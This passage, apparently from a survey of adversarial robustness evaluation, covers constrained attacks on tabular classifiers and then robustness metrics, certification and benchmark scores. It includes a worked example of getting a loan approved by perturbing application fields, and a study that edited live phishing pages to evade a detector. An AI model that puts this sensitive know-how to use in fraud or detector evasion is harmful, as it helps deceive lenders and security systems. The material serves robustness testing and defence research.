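"Imperceptible" has no obvious meaning for a table. Every digit is legible, so no change is too small to see, but a loan officer would find 9,500 no more suspicious than 10,000. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) propose four measures: the L2 distance from the original, the number of columns changed, whether the new record is a statistical outlier, and the size of each change relative to the column's usual spread. They tested five attacks against four models on each of eleven datasets, with numerical columns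 scaled to 0–1. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, BIM (PGD without the random start), Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, an L2 attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

FGSM, PGD and BIM fooled the models most reliably, but they typically needed a budget of 0.3, or 30% of each column's range, before their success levelled off. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, nearly all the records they produced were outliers. For DeepFool the share was 20 to 46%, depending on the model, and He and colleagues rate it the best compromise between success and imperceptibility. Carlini-Wagner made even smaller changes, but sometimes only because the attack failed. Against logistic regression on one dataset, it changed no columns.

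On the neural networks, FGSM and BIM altered at most about 1% of the one-hot columns, while PGD altered about half. PGD's random start is a simpler explanation for this than its projection step, which He et al. credit. The random start moves every value up or down at random, and clipping to the range 0–1 cancels any move below 0 or above 1, which leaves about half the columns changed. If so, these changes had little to do with the gradient, and they produced fractional values in columns that should contain only 0 or 1.

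### One loan record, step by step

Suppose an applicant asks for 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months. For an amount A, a monthly rate r and t months, the instalment is

instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Here 1.01³⁶ is about 1.43077, which gives an instalment of 332.14. The applicant has 8 open accounts out of a total of 9.

The classifier computes a linear risk score from the columns, which are scaled to 0–1, using the weights in the table. The application's score is 0.1 above the highest the lender accepts. The attacker wants to lower the score and has an L∞ budget of 0.05 on the scaled columns. The "raw step" column shows the result of one FGSM step.

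| Column | Original | Range | Weight | Raw step | After mask and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 10,000 | 10,000 | +4 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Instalment | 332.14 | 400 | −6 | 352.14 | 315.54 |
| Annual income | 42,000 | 100,000 | −2 | 47,000 | 47,000 |
| Open accounts | 8 | 40 | −3 | 10 | 8 |
| Total accounts | 9 | 80 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Term: 36 months | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Term: 60 months | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0 |

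The raw step lowers the score by 0.85, far more than the attacker needs, but the record breaks three rules. It has 10 open accounts out of 9, a fractional loan term, and an instalment of 352.14 where the formula requires 315.54. To produce a feasible record, the attacker adds several operations to the gradient step:

1. Scale each column, so that a step has a comparable size in all of them.
2. Multiply the step by a mask, which is 1 for columns the attacker can change and 0 for the others. In this example, the mask freezes both account columns.
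3. Take the gradient step and clip the result to the budget and to each column's valid range.
4. Round whole-number columns, and set the largest value in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0.
5. Repair dependent columns, here by recomputing the instalment from the amount, rate and term. If a broken rule has no repair, reject the record.
6. Run the classifier on the finished record, because rounding and repair may have undone the misclassification.

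The lower amount reduces the score by 0.20 and the higher income reduces it by 0.10, but the repaired instalment raises it by 0.249. Overall, the score falls by only 0.051, so the lender still refuses the loan.

A better attack exists within the same budget. The instalment is calculated from the amount, so the attacker should consider how changing both together affects the score. Raising the amount to 10,500 adds 0.20 to the score, but it also raises the instalment to 348.75, which subtracts 0.249. Combined with the higher income, these changes lower the score by 0.149, and the lender approves the loan. Repairing the record after each gradient step would not find this attack, because the gradient is computed as if the amount and the instalment were independent, so each step lowers the amount. The attacker has to differentiate through the instalment formula or use a search that compares complete,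 valid records.

Rounding and repair can also cancel an attack's changes or push them outside the budget. A step of 0.01 moves a column with a range of 40 by 0.4, and rounding to the nearest whole number cancels this every time, so the attacker needs to keep an unrounded copy between steps. Restoring one-hot groups by their largest value also cancels changes. With any L∞ budget below 0.5, the original category stays the largest, so the attack can never switch categories. A repair made after clipping may push a column outside the budget, so a tester should check the budget again at the end.

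There can be more than one way to repair a record that breaks a rule. If the threat model let the attacker open accounts, the record with 10 open accounts out of 9 could become 9 out of 9 or 10 out of 10, and the classifier's output might differ between the two.

### Weights, penalties and search

LowProFool (2019) was an early attempt to define imperceptibility for tables. It assumes that an expert who checks a record looks mainly at the columns that matter for the decision, so the attacker should change the others. As He and colleagues describe it, the attacker first computes a weight v for each numerical column, the absolute value of its correlation with the outcome. The attacker then looks for a change δ that alters the prediction while minimising

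‖δ ⊙ v‖ₚ²

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists column by column. If income has a weight of 0.40 and months at the current address a weight of 0.02, the attacker can move the address column twenty times as far as income for the same cost. The attack works only if the classifier relies on columns that correlate weakly with the outcome. LowProFool's designers dropped all categorical columns, and the weights do nothing to enforce rules between the remaining ones.

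C-PGD turns each such rule into a penalty and adds it to the loss. "Open accounts cannot exceed total accounts" becomes max(0, open − total), which is 1 for the record with 10 and 9. The instalment rule becomes the gap between the stated and the computed instalment, which is 36.60 after the raw step in the example. C-PGD can use any differentiable rule this way, but the attacker can accept a small violation in return for a large increase in loss. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) tested C-PGD on a dataset of phishing pages. The classifier misclassified 99.4% of the resulting records, but only 3.7% satisfied all the constraints. CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) is a later gradient attack for constrained tables that adapts its step size during the run.

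MOEVA replaces the gradient with an evolutionary search and requires only the model's output probabilities. The attacker creates many altered copies of a record and scores each on three objectives: the probability of the correct class, the distance from the original, and the total violation of the constraints. A genetic algorithm keeps the copies with the best trade-offs, combines and mutates them, and repeats. In the loan example, the search could find the record with the larger loan because it scores complete records instead of choosing a direction for each column separately. MOEVA also works on gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no useful input gradient and are common in fraud detection, according to Zeng and colleagues. Because MOEVA needs many queries, CAA runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only for the records that CAPGD fails to break.

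These attacks require someone to write down the rules for each dataset. TabularBench provides such rules, constrained attacks, and a large public ranking of deep learning models for tables, which makes it the closest tabular counterpart to RobustBench.

### Constraints mined from the data: CaFA

For many datasets, nobody has written the rules down. Ben-Tov and colleagues built CaFA to find the rules automatically and then attack without breaking them. Their attacker has white-box access and a sample of data, and proceeds in three stages.

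CaFA mines the data for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that no pair of records should meet. For loans, one constraint might be that the smaller of two loans with the same rate and term cannot have the higher instalment. If the training data contain a loan of 9,800 at 1% over 36 months with an instalment of 325.50, the raw step's record breaks this constraint, because it has a loan of 9,500 with an instalment of 352.14. To allow for faulty records, the mining algorithm accepts constraints that up to 1% of the data violate. CaFA then ranks the constraints and keeps 5,000, each paired with one training record for comparison.

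TabPGD adapts PGD to columns of different types. It multiplies each step by the column's range and rounds whole-number columns afterwards. For a categorical column, it adds up the gradients over all steps so far and picks the category with the largest total. This lets it switch categories when a small budget on one-hot values would prevent the change. Numerical values can change by at most 1/30 of their column's range. The attack stops when the classifier makes an error.

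An optional extension, CWL0, cut the number of changed columns by as much as half. In each of up to 30 rounds, it multiplies each column's change by its gradient, divides the product by the column's range, freezes the column with the lowest result, and runs TabPGD again.

**Projecting.** A constraint solver then repairs the record. CaFA frees columns for the solver to change, starting with the least constrained, and uses binary search to find the smallest number that allows a valid solution, up to half of all columns. The solver doesn't use the classifier's output, so the repair can undo the attack. On the phishing data, the classifier misclassified 99.8% of records after TabPGD alone, but only 19.4% satisfied the constraints. After projection, 88.5% satisfied them, while the share misclassified fell to 78.5%. The share that were both valid and misclassified rose from 19.3% to 67.0%.

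The table gives the feasible success rate for a standard neural network on three datasets. The bank data concern whether customers buy a service.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPGD, then projection | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then projection | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| MOEVA | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| PGD, then projection | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
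| PGD | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |

CaFA leads on all three, and it changes columns by far smaller amounts. MOEVA's successful phishing records changed some column by an average of 20% of its range, compared with 1 to 2% for CaFA. The low rates are hard to interpret because the published definition counts every misclassified test record, including those the network got wrong before the attack. The network misclassified 11% of the bank records before any were altered, so 8.8% may reflect very few successful attacks.

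The feasible success rate also depends on the quality of the constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure completeness, the share of genuine records that satisfy the constraints, and soundness, the share of deliberately broken records that violate them. On the bank data, 100 constraints accepted 99.1% of genuine records but rejected only 7.1% of broken ones. A set of 3.5 million rejected all the broken records but also 86% of the genuine ones. The chosen set of 5,000 accepted 88.3% of genuine records and rejected 75.1% of broken ones. The attack succeeded on about 78% of records under a weak set of constraints and about 30% under a strong set. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of the constraints' quality.

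The same problem affects an earlier claim that constraints make models harder to attack. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded this after their attacks on the phishing data succeeded on at most 60% of records under constraints mined by a different algorithm. CaFA reached 87.6% with the same kind of constraints, which means that much of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks. But those constraints detected only about 8% of broken bank records, so they may hardly have restricted the attacker.

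Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether feasible records could correspond to real web pages. They took 11 live phishing pages, generated an adversarial record for each, and tried to edit the page by hand to match. For one page, this meant making the web address one character longer with one digit fewer, and adding a function that submits information by email. They put the function in a part of the code that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before. Up to about 55% of the pages evaded the detector in this way. Using the mined constraints did no better here than changing as few columns as possible, because the mining had missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. The percentage is rough, since there were only 11 pages, but it suggests that satisfying mined constraints does not guarantee that a record could exist.

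### Attacks that see only the label

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are label-only attacks that start from a misclassified input and move towards the original. Boundary Attack takes small random steps, while HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the decision boundary from batches of queries, which usually makes it faster. Both came from image research and treat every column as a continuous number.

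In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a gradient-boosted tree model that detects intrusions in network traffic from four columns: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. On 1,000 test records, unconstrained HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the predictions. But the perturbed records contained values up to 247,739 in the one-hot columns for the connection state, which can hold only 0 or 1. A decision tree checks only whether a value is above a threshold, which probably explains why such values worked as well as a 1.

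In the constrained versions, Silva and colleagues round integer features to whole numbers and keep only the largest value in each one-hot group. HopSkipJump then changed 42.9% of predictions and Boundary Attack 9.4%, down from 68.8%. They apply the constraints only after the attack has finished, so the attacker cannot try again when the correction restores the right label.

The model is still vulnerable to valid attacks despite these lower figures. In these tests, A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed numbers by up to 20% and replaced categories with other valid ones. It changed 89.2% of the predictions, more than unconstrained HopSkipJump, and took 0.17 seconds instead of more than three minutes. Testing with only the constrained Boundary Attack would have missed nearly all of this weakness. The study covers one model and one dataset with very few columns, and its constraints include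 no rules relating one column to another.

Discarding invalid records after an unsuitable attack can also make a vulnerable model appear robust, because few successes are left to count. AURORA, a tool by Silva and colleagues, discounts invalid and distant records before it computes a robustness score from 0 to 100. Discounting reduced HopSkipJump's success rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. The model therefore scored 83 on average ("very robust") and 73 in the worst case ("robust") under unconstrained attacks. Under A2PM and the constrained attacks, it scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case ("not robust"). Silva and colleagues warn against relying on the higher scores.

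### How the protocol changes the conclusion

FraudBench tests this effect directly. Zeng and colleagues keep the model, data, attack and budget fixed and change only how the constraints enter. They compare four protocols:

- an unconstrained attack;
- the same attack, with infeasible records filtered out afterwards;
- an attack with repair after every step;
- an attack with repair after every step and a mask for the columns that the attacker cannot change.

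The attack is CAPGD with ten steps and an L∞ budget of 0.1 on standardised columns. The repair recomputes the instalment for loans in the Lending Club dataset. It restores the one-hot groups for IEEE-CIS, which holds online transactions, and Sparkov, which holds simulated card payments. The table shows how many records changed a neural network's prediction and satisfied all the rules, averaged over three runs.

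| Dataset | Unconstrained | Filtered afterwards | Repair at each step | Repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A tester who filtered the Lending Club records would have found fewer than four realistic attacks on average, although more than 2,800 were available within the same budget.

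Although the mask restricts the attacker, it raised the count of feasible successful records on this dataset. Without the mask, 27% of the successful records still broke a rule, because the repair fixed only the instalment and did not enforce other rules, such as the one on open accounts. The mask froze the columns in those rules, so all the successful records were feasible. The total number of changed predictions was about 2,830 in both cases. On IEEE-CIS the mask lowered the count, because the model relied mostly on columns that the attacker could not change. A threat model for tabular data therefore has to specify separately which records are feasible and which columns the attacker can change.

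The counts for IEEE-CIS and Sparkov may be too low. If the budget of 0.1 applies to one-hot values of 0 and 1, the repair always restores the original category, as in the loan example. The test would then exclude attackers who switch categories.

Zeng and colleagues also report PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks rare positive cases above the rest. On Lending Club it fell from 0.308 to 0.105 under the unconstrained attack and under both attacks with repair, but with filtering it was 0.306. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov the filtered score equals the clean score to three decimals, even though no feasible adversarial records remained to be scored. This would happen if the rejected records were restored to their original values, in which case the filtered PR-AUC mostly measures clean performance.

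The benchmark ranks models using Square Attack because gradient attacks cannot handle tree models. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first of three models under the unconstrained attack, and XGBoost, a tree model, ranked last. After filtering, XGBoost ranked first and the neural network last. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the protocol can change which model a bank would choose. But neither ranking shows which model best withstands an attacker who follows the rules, because the benchmark has no Square Attack results with repair during the attack.

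The benchmark does use the protocol with repair and mask to evaluate defences. Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on Lending Club from 0.105 to 0.316, while clipping values more than three standard deviations from the mean left it at 0.105. Clipping could hardly have helped, because perturbations limited to a tenth of a standard deviation rarely push an ordinary value past that threshold.

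### Budgets in money

A norm treats equal changes in scaled columns as equally difficult. In the loan example, reporting 5,000 more income and borrowing 500 less each use the full budget of 0.05. For a fraudster who never intends to repay, a forged payslip might cost 200, while the smaller loan costs 500 in lost proceeds. Borrowing 500 more, the change that made the attack succeed, costs nothing and increases the proceeds. A norm cannot represent this difference between borrowing more and borrowing less because it assigns the same value to an increase and a decrease of the same size.

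Ben-Tov and colleagues describe an approach by Kireev and colleagues that sets the budget in money. The tester assigns a price to changes in each column, adds up the prices of all the changes in a record, and allows only records whose total stays within the budget. If the budget is the attacker's expected gain, the test covers every profitable attack. This budget can differ from record to record, because an expensive change may be worthwhile only for a large loan.

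Someone has to set the prices by hand for each dataset, and those prices may be little better than guesses. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead use an automatic substitute, limiting the size and number of changes. This worked reasonably well in their phishing study because changing one character in a web address was easy, while a larger change might have required buying a new domain. Zeng and colleagues use a plain norm, which they call a stress test rather than a full model of the attacker's costs, and recommend monetary budgets for future work. Until reliable prices exist, a tester can run the same attack under several plausible price lists and check whether the ranking of the models changes.

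## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

Researchers check whether the classifier labels each test input correctly before and after an attack perturbs it. They summarize the results with several measures, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the drop

On a test set of N inputs, the classifier gets n₀ right without perturbation and still gets n₁ of those n₀ right under the attack.

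| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (C) | n₀ / N | Any effect of an attack |
| Robust accuracy (R) | n₁ / N | How many of the errors existed before the attack |
| Absolute drop | C − R | The level of accuracy before and after |
| Relative drop | (C − R) / C | The level of accuracy before and after |
| Attack success rate | (n₀ − n₁) / n₀ | The inputs that were wrong from the start |

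With these definitions, the relative drop equals the attack success rate. They differ when a paper defines success in another way, as Ben-Tov and colleagues do.

Suppose model A has 98% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, and model B has 80% and 38%.

| Model | Clean | Robust | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% | 58 points | 59.2% |
| B | 80% | 38% | 42 points | 52.5% |

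B has the smaller drop on both measures, but out of 1,000 attacked inputs, A classifies 400 correctly and B 380. Without an attack, A classifies 180 more correctly than B. B's drop is smaller mainly because its accuracy is lower to begin with. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every image "stop" has no drop and an attack success rate of zero at any perturbation budget.

Papers should therefore report clean accuracy (C) and robust accuracy (R) together. A reader can compute both drops from these figures, but cannot recover the figures from a drop. Choosing a model also requires both figures. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the inputs, the expected accuracy is (1 − q)·C + q·R. A has higher expected accuracy than a third model with 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy when q is below about 29%, and lower when q is above that. Operators rarely know q in advance, but they can often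 tell whether it is closer to 1% or 50%.

### Accuracy at more than one budget

Robust accuracy describes a single perturbation budget, ε. Plotting it against ε can reveal differences that do not show at the usual budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods for a small CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack. At 8/255, training on ten-step PGD perturbations gave 46.95% robust accuracy, and FreeAT, a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, gave 40.23%. At 16/255, the figures were 22.29% and zero. These figures compare methods, and if a separate network was trained for each budget, they do not trace the curve of any single model.

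Another option is to record, for each input, the size r of the smallest successful perturbation, with r = 0 for inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of inputs with r above ε, and the median of r is the budget at which the curve falls to 50%. The median condenses the curve into one number but hides how widely the sizes vary. Here are two invented models tested on five images, with sizes in brightness levels:

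| Model | Smallest successful perturbations | Median | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0, 2, 6, 9, 20 | 6 | 40% |
| D | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0% |

D has the higher median, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can fool it on every image. The median also depends on which inputs the tester includes. Leaving out the image that C misclassified before any perturbation raises C's median from 6 to 7.5. Attacks such as Carlini-Wagner and FAB return the smallest perturbation they can find, which may be larger than the smallest that exists, so a reported median may be too high.

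### The share of random perturbations that cause an error

Some researchers ask how often a random change causes an error, instead of whether any change within the budget does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of an input x with true label y as

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

where δ is a random perturbation of size at most γ, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. The share of random perturbations that cause an error is 1 − PR, and a tester can estimate it by sampling. If 3 of 10,000 random changes fool the classifier, the share is 0.03%. That may be an acceptable risk for a camera with a noisy sensor, but an attacker needs only one of those changes, and a gradient can lead to it directly. Even a sample of 10,000 with no errors leaves a true share of up to about 0.03% plausible at 95% confidence.

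Zhang and colleagues consider probabilistic robustness (PR) more practical than worst-case robustness, because many applications only need to keep the risk below a threshold. Their benchmark covers 229 models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness more than methods designed for random perturbations did, but those methods kept higher clean accuracy. PR values are comparable only if they were measured with the same noise distribution.

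Adversarial training also doesn't protect against every natural disturbance. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of corruption.

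### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful perturbation proves that the classifier is not robust on that input, but a classifier that withstands one attack might still fail against a better one. Apart from sampling error, measured robust accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than the true value.

A tester can lower this upper bound as AutoAttack does, by running several attacks and counting an input as correct only if the classifier predicts correctly on the original and on every attacked version. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls this measure "ensemble accuracy". In the following invented example, a tick marks a correct prediction.

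| Image | Clean | PGD | FAB | Square | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 5 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

No single attack brings accuracy below 60%, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds on every image except the first. Averaging accuracy over the three attacks would give 67%, which is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one at random. The score should also include the prediction on the clean image, because an attack can accidentally correct an error, as Square Attack did on image 5.

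Testers can save computation by running each attack only on the inputs that earlier attacks failed to break. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this with 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which a network classified 46 correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of them. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss then broke one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same images had left 58% correct.

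A network's accuracy under one attack can be far higher than its worst-case accuracy. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face-recognition network with a privacy defence called MID had 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack but 0% in the worst case, with an L∞ perturbation budget of 0.031.

AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so RobustBench also lists the best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest value that any accepted evaluation has found. For one CIFAR-10 model based on differential equations, AutoAttack gave 71.28%, but adding perturbations transferred from a related network reduced this to 64.20%. The two values agree exactly or nearly for most listed models, though in many cases this may only be because nobody has tried a tailored attack.

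### Why a certificate gives a lower bound

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of an input within the budget changes the model's correct prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof. True robust accuracy is at least this high and may be higher, because a proof method can fail on an input that is robust.

A tester who has both bounds can sometimes locate the true robust accuracy closely. One small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench list has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its true robust accuracy on the test set lies between these values, which differ by about 40 of 10,000 images. This precision comes with a low clean accuracy of 44.73%. Most models on the list have no certificate, so only the upper bound is known for them.

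Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks. Croce and colleagues cite the 2019 version by Cohen and colleagues as an example of a defence with provable guarantees. It turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the most frequent label. The certificate applies to this majority vote and uses the L2 norm. For each image, the tester proceeds as follows:

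1. Choose a noise level σ. The classifier should have trained on images with the same noise, or it will do badly on the noisy copies.
2. Classify a small number of noisy copies, perhaps 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
3. Classify a fresh and larger set of noisy copies, perhaps 10,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that the classifier returns the candidate for a noisy copy.
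5. If p is above 0.5, certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, which counts as an error.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier returns "stop" for 9,000 of the 10,000 copies. The observed share is 0.90, and the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.23, or about 0.31. If "stop" is the true label, no perturbation with an L2 size below 0.31 can make the smoothed classifier wrong on this image.

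The proof works because a small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. If the perturbation has L2 size d, the probability of "stop" cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). At d = 0.2 this lower bound is Φ(1.23 − 0.80), or about 67%. The bound reaches 50% at the certified radius, where another label could win the vote. The worst case is a classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation, because the shift then moves copies straight towards the boundary.

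The radius of 0.31 is below the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Certifying 0.5 at this noise level would require a p of at least 0.977. Even if all 10,000 copies returned "stop", the radius would be only about 0.80, because a finite sample cannot prove that p equals 1. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also obscures the image, which usually lowers both p and clean accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.31 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.31/√3,072, or about 1.4/255. Because p is estimated from a sample, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For a hybrid classifier, the proof must also cover how the rules combine the networks' outputs.

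### Sampling error

Robust accuracy on a test set is an estimate of robust accuracy on all inputs of the same kind. For a measured accuracy R on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√(R · (1 − R) / n)

For R = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 46.9% to 53.1%. With 10,000 images the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and with the 50 images in the example by Croce and colleagues it is about 7 points. The network in that example scored 52% on those 50 images and 59.53% on the full test set, even though the full test used stronger attacks.

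A comparison between two models is more precise when both are tested on the same images, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose that on 1,000 images the first model is right on 60 that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on 40 that the first gets wrong. The first leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1.0 point. If the models were tested on two separate sets of 1,000 images, with accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. These standard errors don't include the error from a weak attack or the variation between training runs.

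### Current scores of networks without rules

A hybrid classifier's results are hard to interpret without the scores that networks reach on their own. The table shows these scores, as percentages, for an undefended network and for the top entry on RobustBench as of April 2026. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate list for that dataset, which contains small photographs in 100 classes.

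| Dataset and budget | Undefended: clean | Undefended: robust | Top entry: clean | Top entry: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 94.78 | 0.00 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 94.78 | 0.00 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | not listed | not listed | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 76.52 | 0.00 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

A hybrid with 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would score 60 points higher than an undefended network but nearly 14 points lower than the best network on the list. That network is very large and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. A small network is a fairer comparison for most hybrids, and the best ResNet-18 variant on the list, also trained with synthetic images, reaches 58.50%.

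*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 1,000 images at a perturbation size of 4/255. The scores came from ARES, a robustness benchmark, and Reznik and colleagues confirmed them on the same images.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
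| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Testing with PGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points, with the largest error for the least robust network. RobustBench lists 59.56% for the same Swin-L network, 2.7 points lower. The standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, so chance could explain much of that difference.

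Networks with high robust accuracy can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated images to which pairs of robust networks confidently assigned different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to generate the images, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

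Some published scores are higher than those on RobustBench, whose newest entries date from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer that reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 in their own AutoAttack tests. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet in the L∞ norm, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. The ImageNet figure is comparable with those in the table only if its perturbation budget is also 4/255.

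The randomised network of Habibi and colleagues scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They used the randomised version of AutoAttack and do not consider their results directly comparable with RobustBench's. RobustBench generally excludes models with random predictions, near-zero gradients or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because these features often make attacks harder without making the model more robust. A hybrid that searches for the most probable label by repeated optimisation could be excluded too, so its designers would have to provide their own convincing evaluation.

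### The cost in clean accuracy

The top ImageNet entry has higher clean accuracy than the undefended network in the table, but it is a large transformer and the undefended network is a much smaller ResNet-50, so comparing them doesn't show whether robustness reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in percentage points.

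| Dataset and budget | All robust models, against the best ordinary model | All robust models, against the same or a similar architecture | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The comparison by architecture better estimates how much accuracy is lost to robust training, because the best ordinary models also benefit from other designs and training methods. The estimate is still rough, because Bunzel had no published accuracy for the exact architecture of about half the models and used a related one instead. Using only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 shortfall from 17.5 to 14.0 points. Some robust models also had extra training data, and if their ordinary counterparts lacked it, the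 shortfall understates the accuracy lost.

Bunzel's figures for robust accuracy need more caution, because they come from AutoAttack alone. Under AutoAttack, a model with an added component called MeanSparse leads all four lists, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Versions of Auto-PGD adapted to MeanSparse reduced that accuracy to 73.10%. MeanSparse doesn't lead any of the lists when models are ranked by their best-known figures.

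Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that finds it inherent, and later work that claims to reconcile clean and robust accuracy. In practice, more data and computation can raise both. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer for 1,000 passes, first on CIFAR-10 images alone and then on a mixture with 90% synthetic images. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%, and accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.9% to 73.8%. Their largest model reached 95.76% clean accuracy, above the undefended network on RobustBench but below the best ordinary model's 99.5%.

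Combining networks can also reduce the loss of accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network without further training, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It uses no rules, so a rule-based hybrid has to beat this kind of mixture, as well as a single robust network, to support a claim that it balances the two accuracies better.

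## Checking that an attack was strong and a comparison fair

A high robust accuracy can mean that a classifier resists perturbations, or that the attack failed for a technical reason. A common one is gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the gradients that the attack follows. Hybrid classifiers are especially prone to it because many rules have only yes-or-no outputs. Even under a strong attack, a hybrid's advantage may come from something other than its rules, such as extra training labels, so testers also need control experiments.

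### How rounding stops PGD

Take a classifier with one input x between 0 and 1. It rounds x to one decimal place, which gives g(x), and then computes the score

s = 5.5 − 10·g(x)

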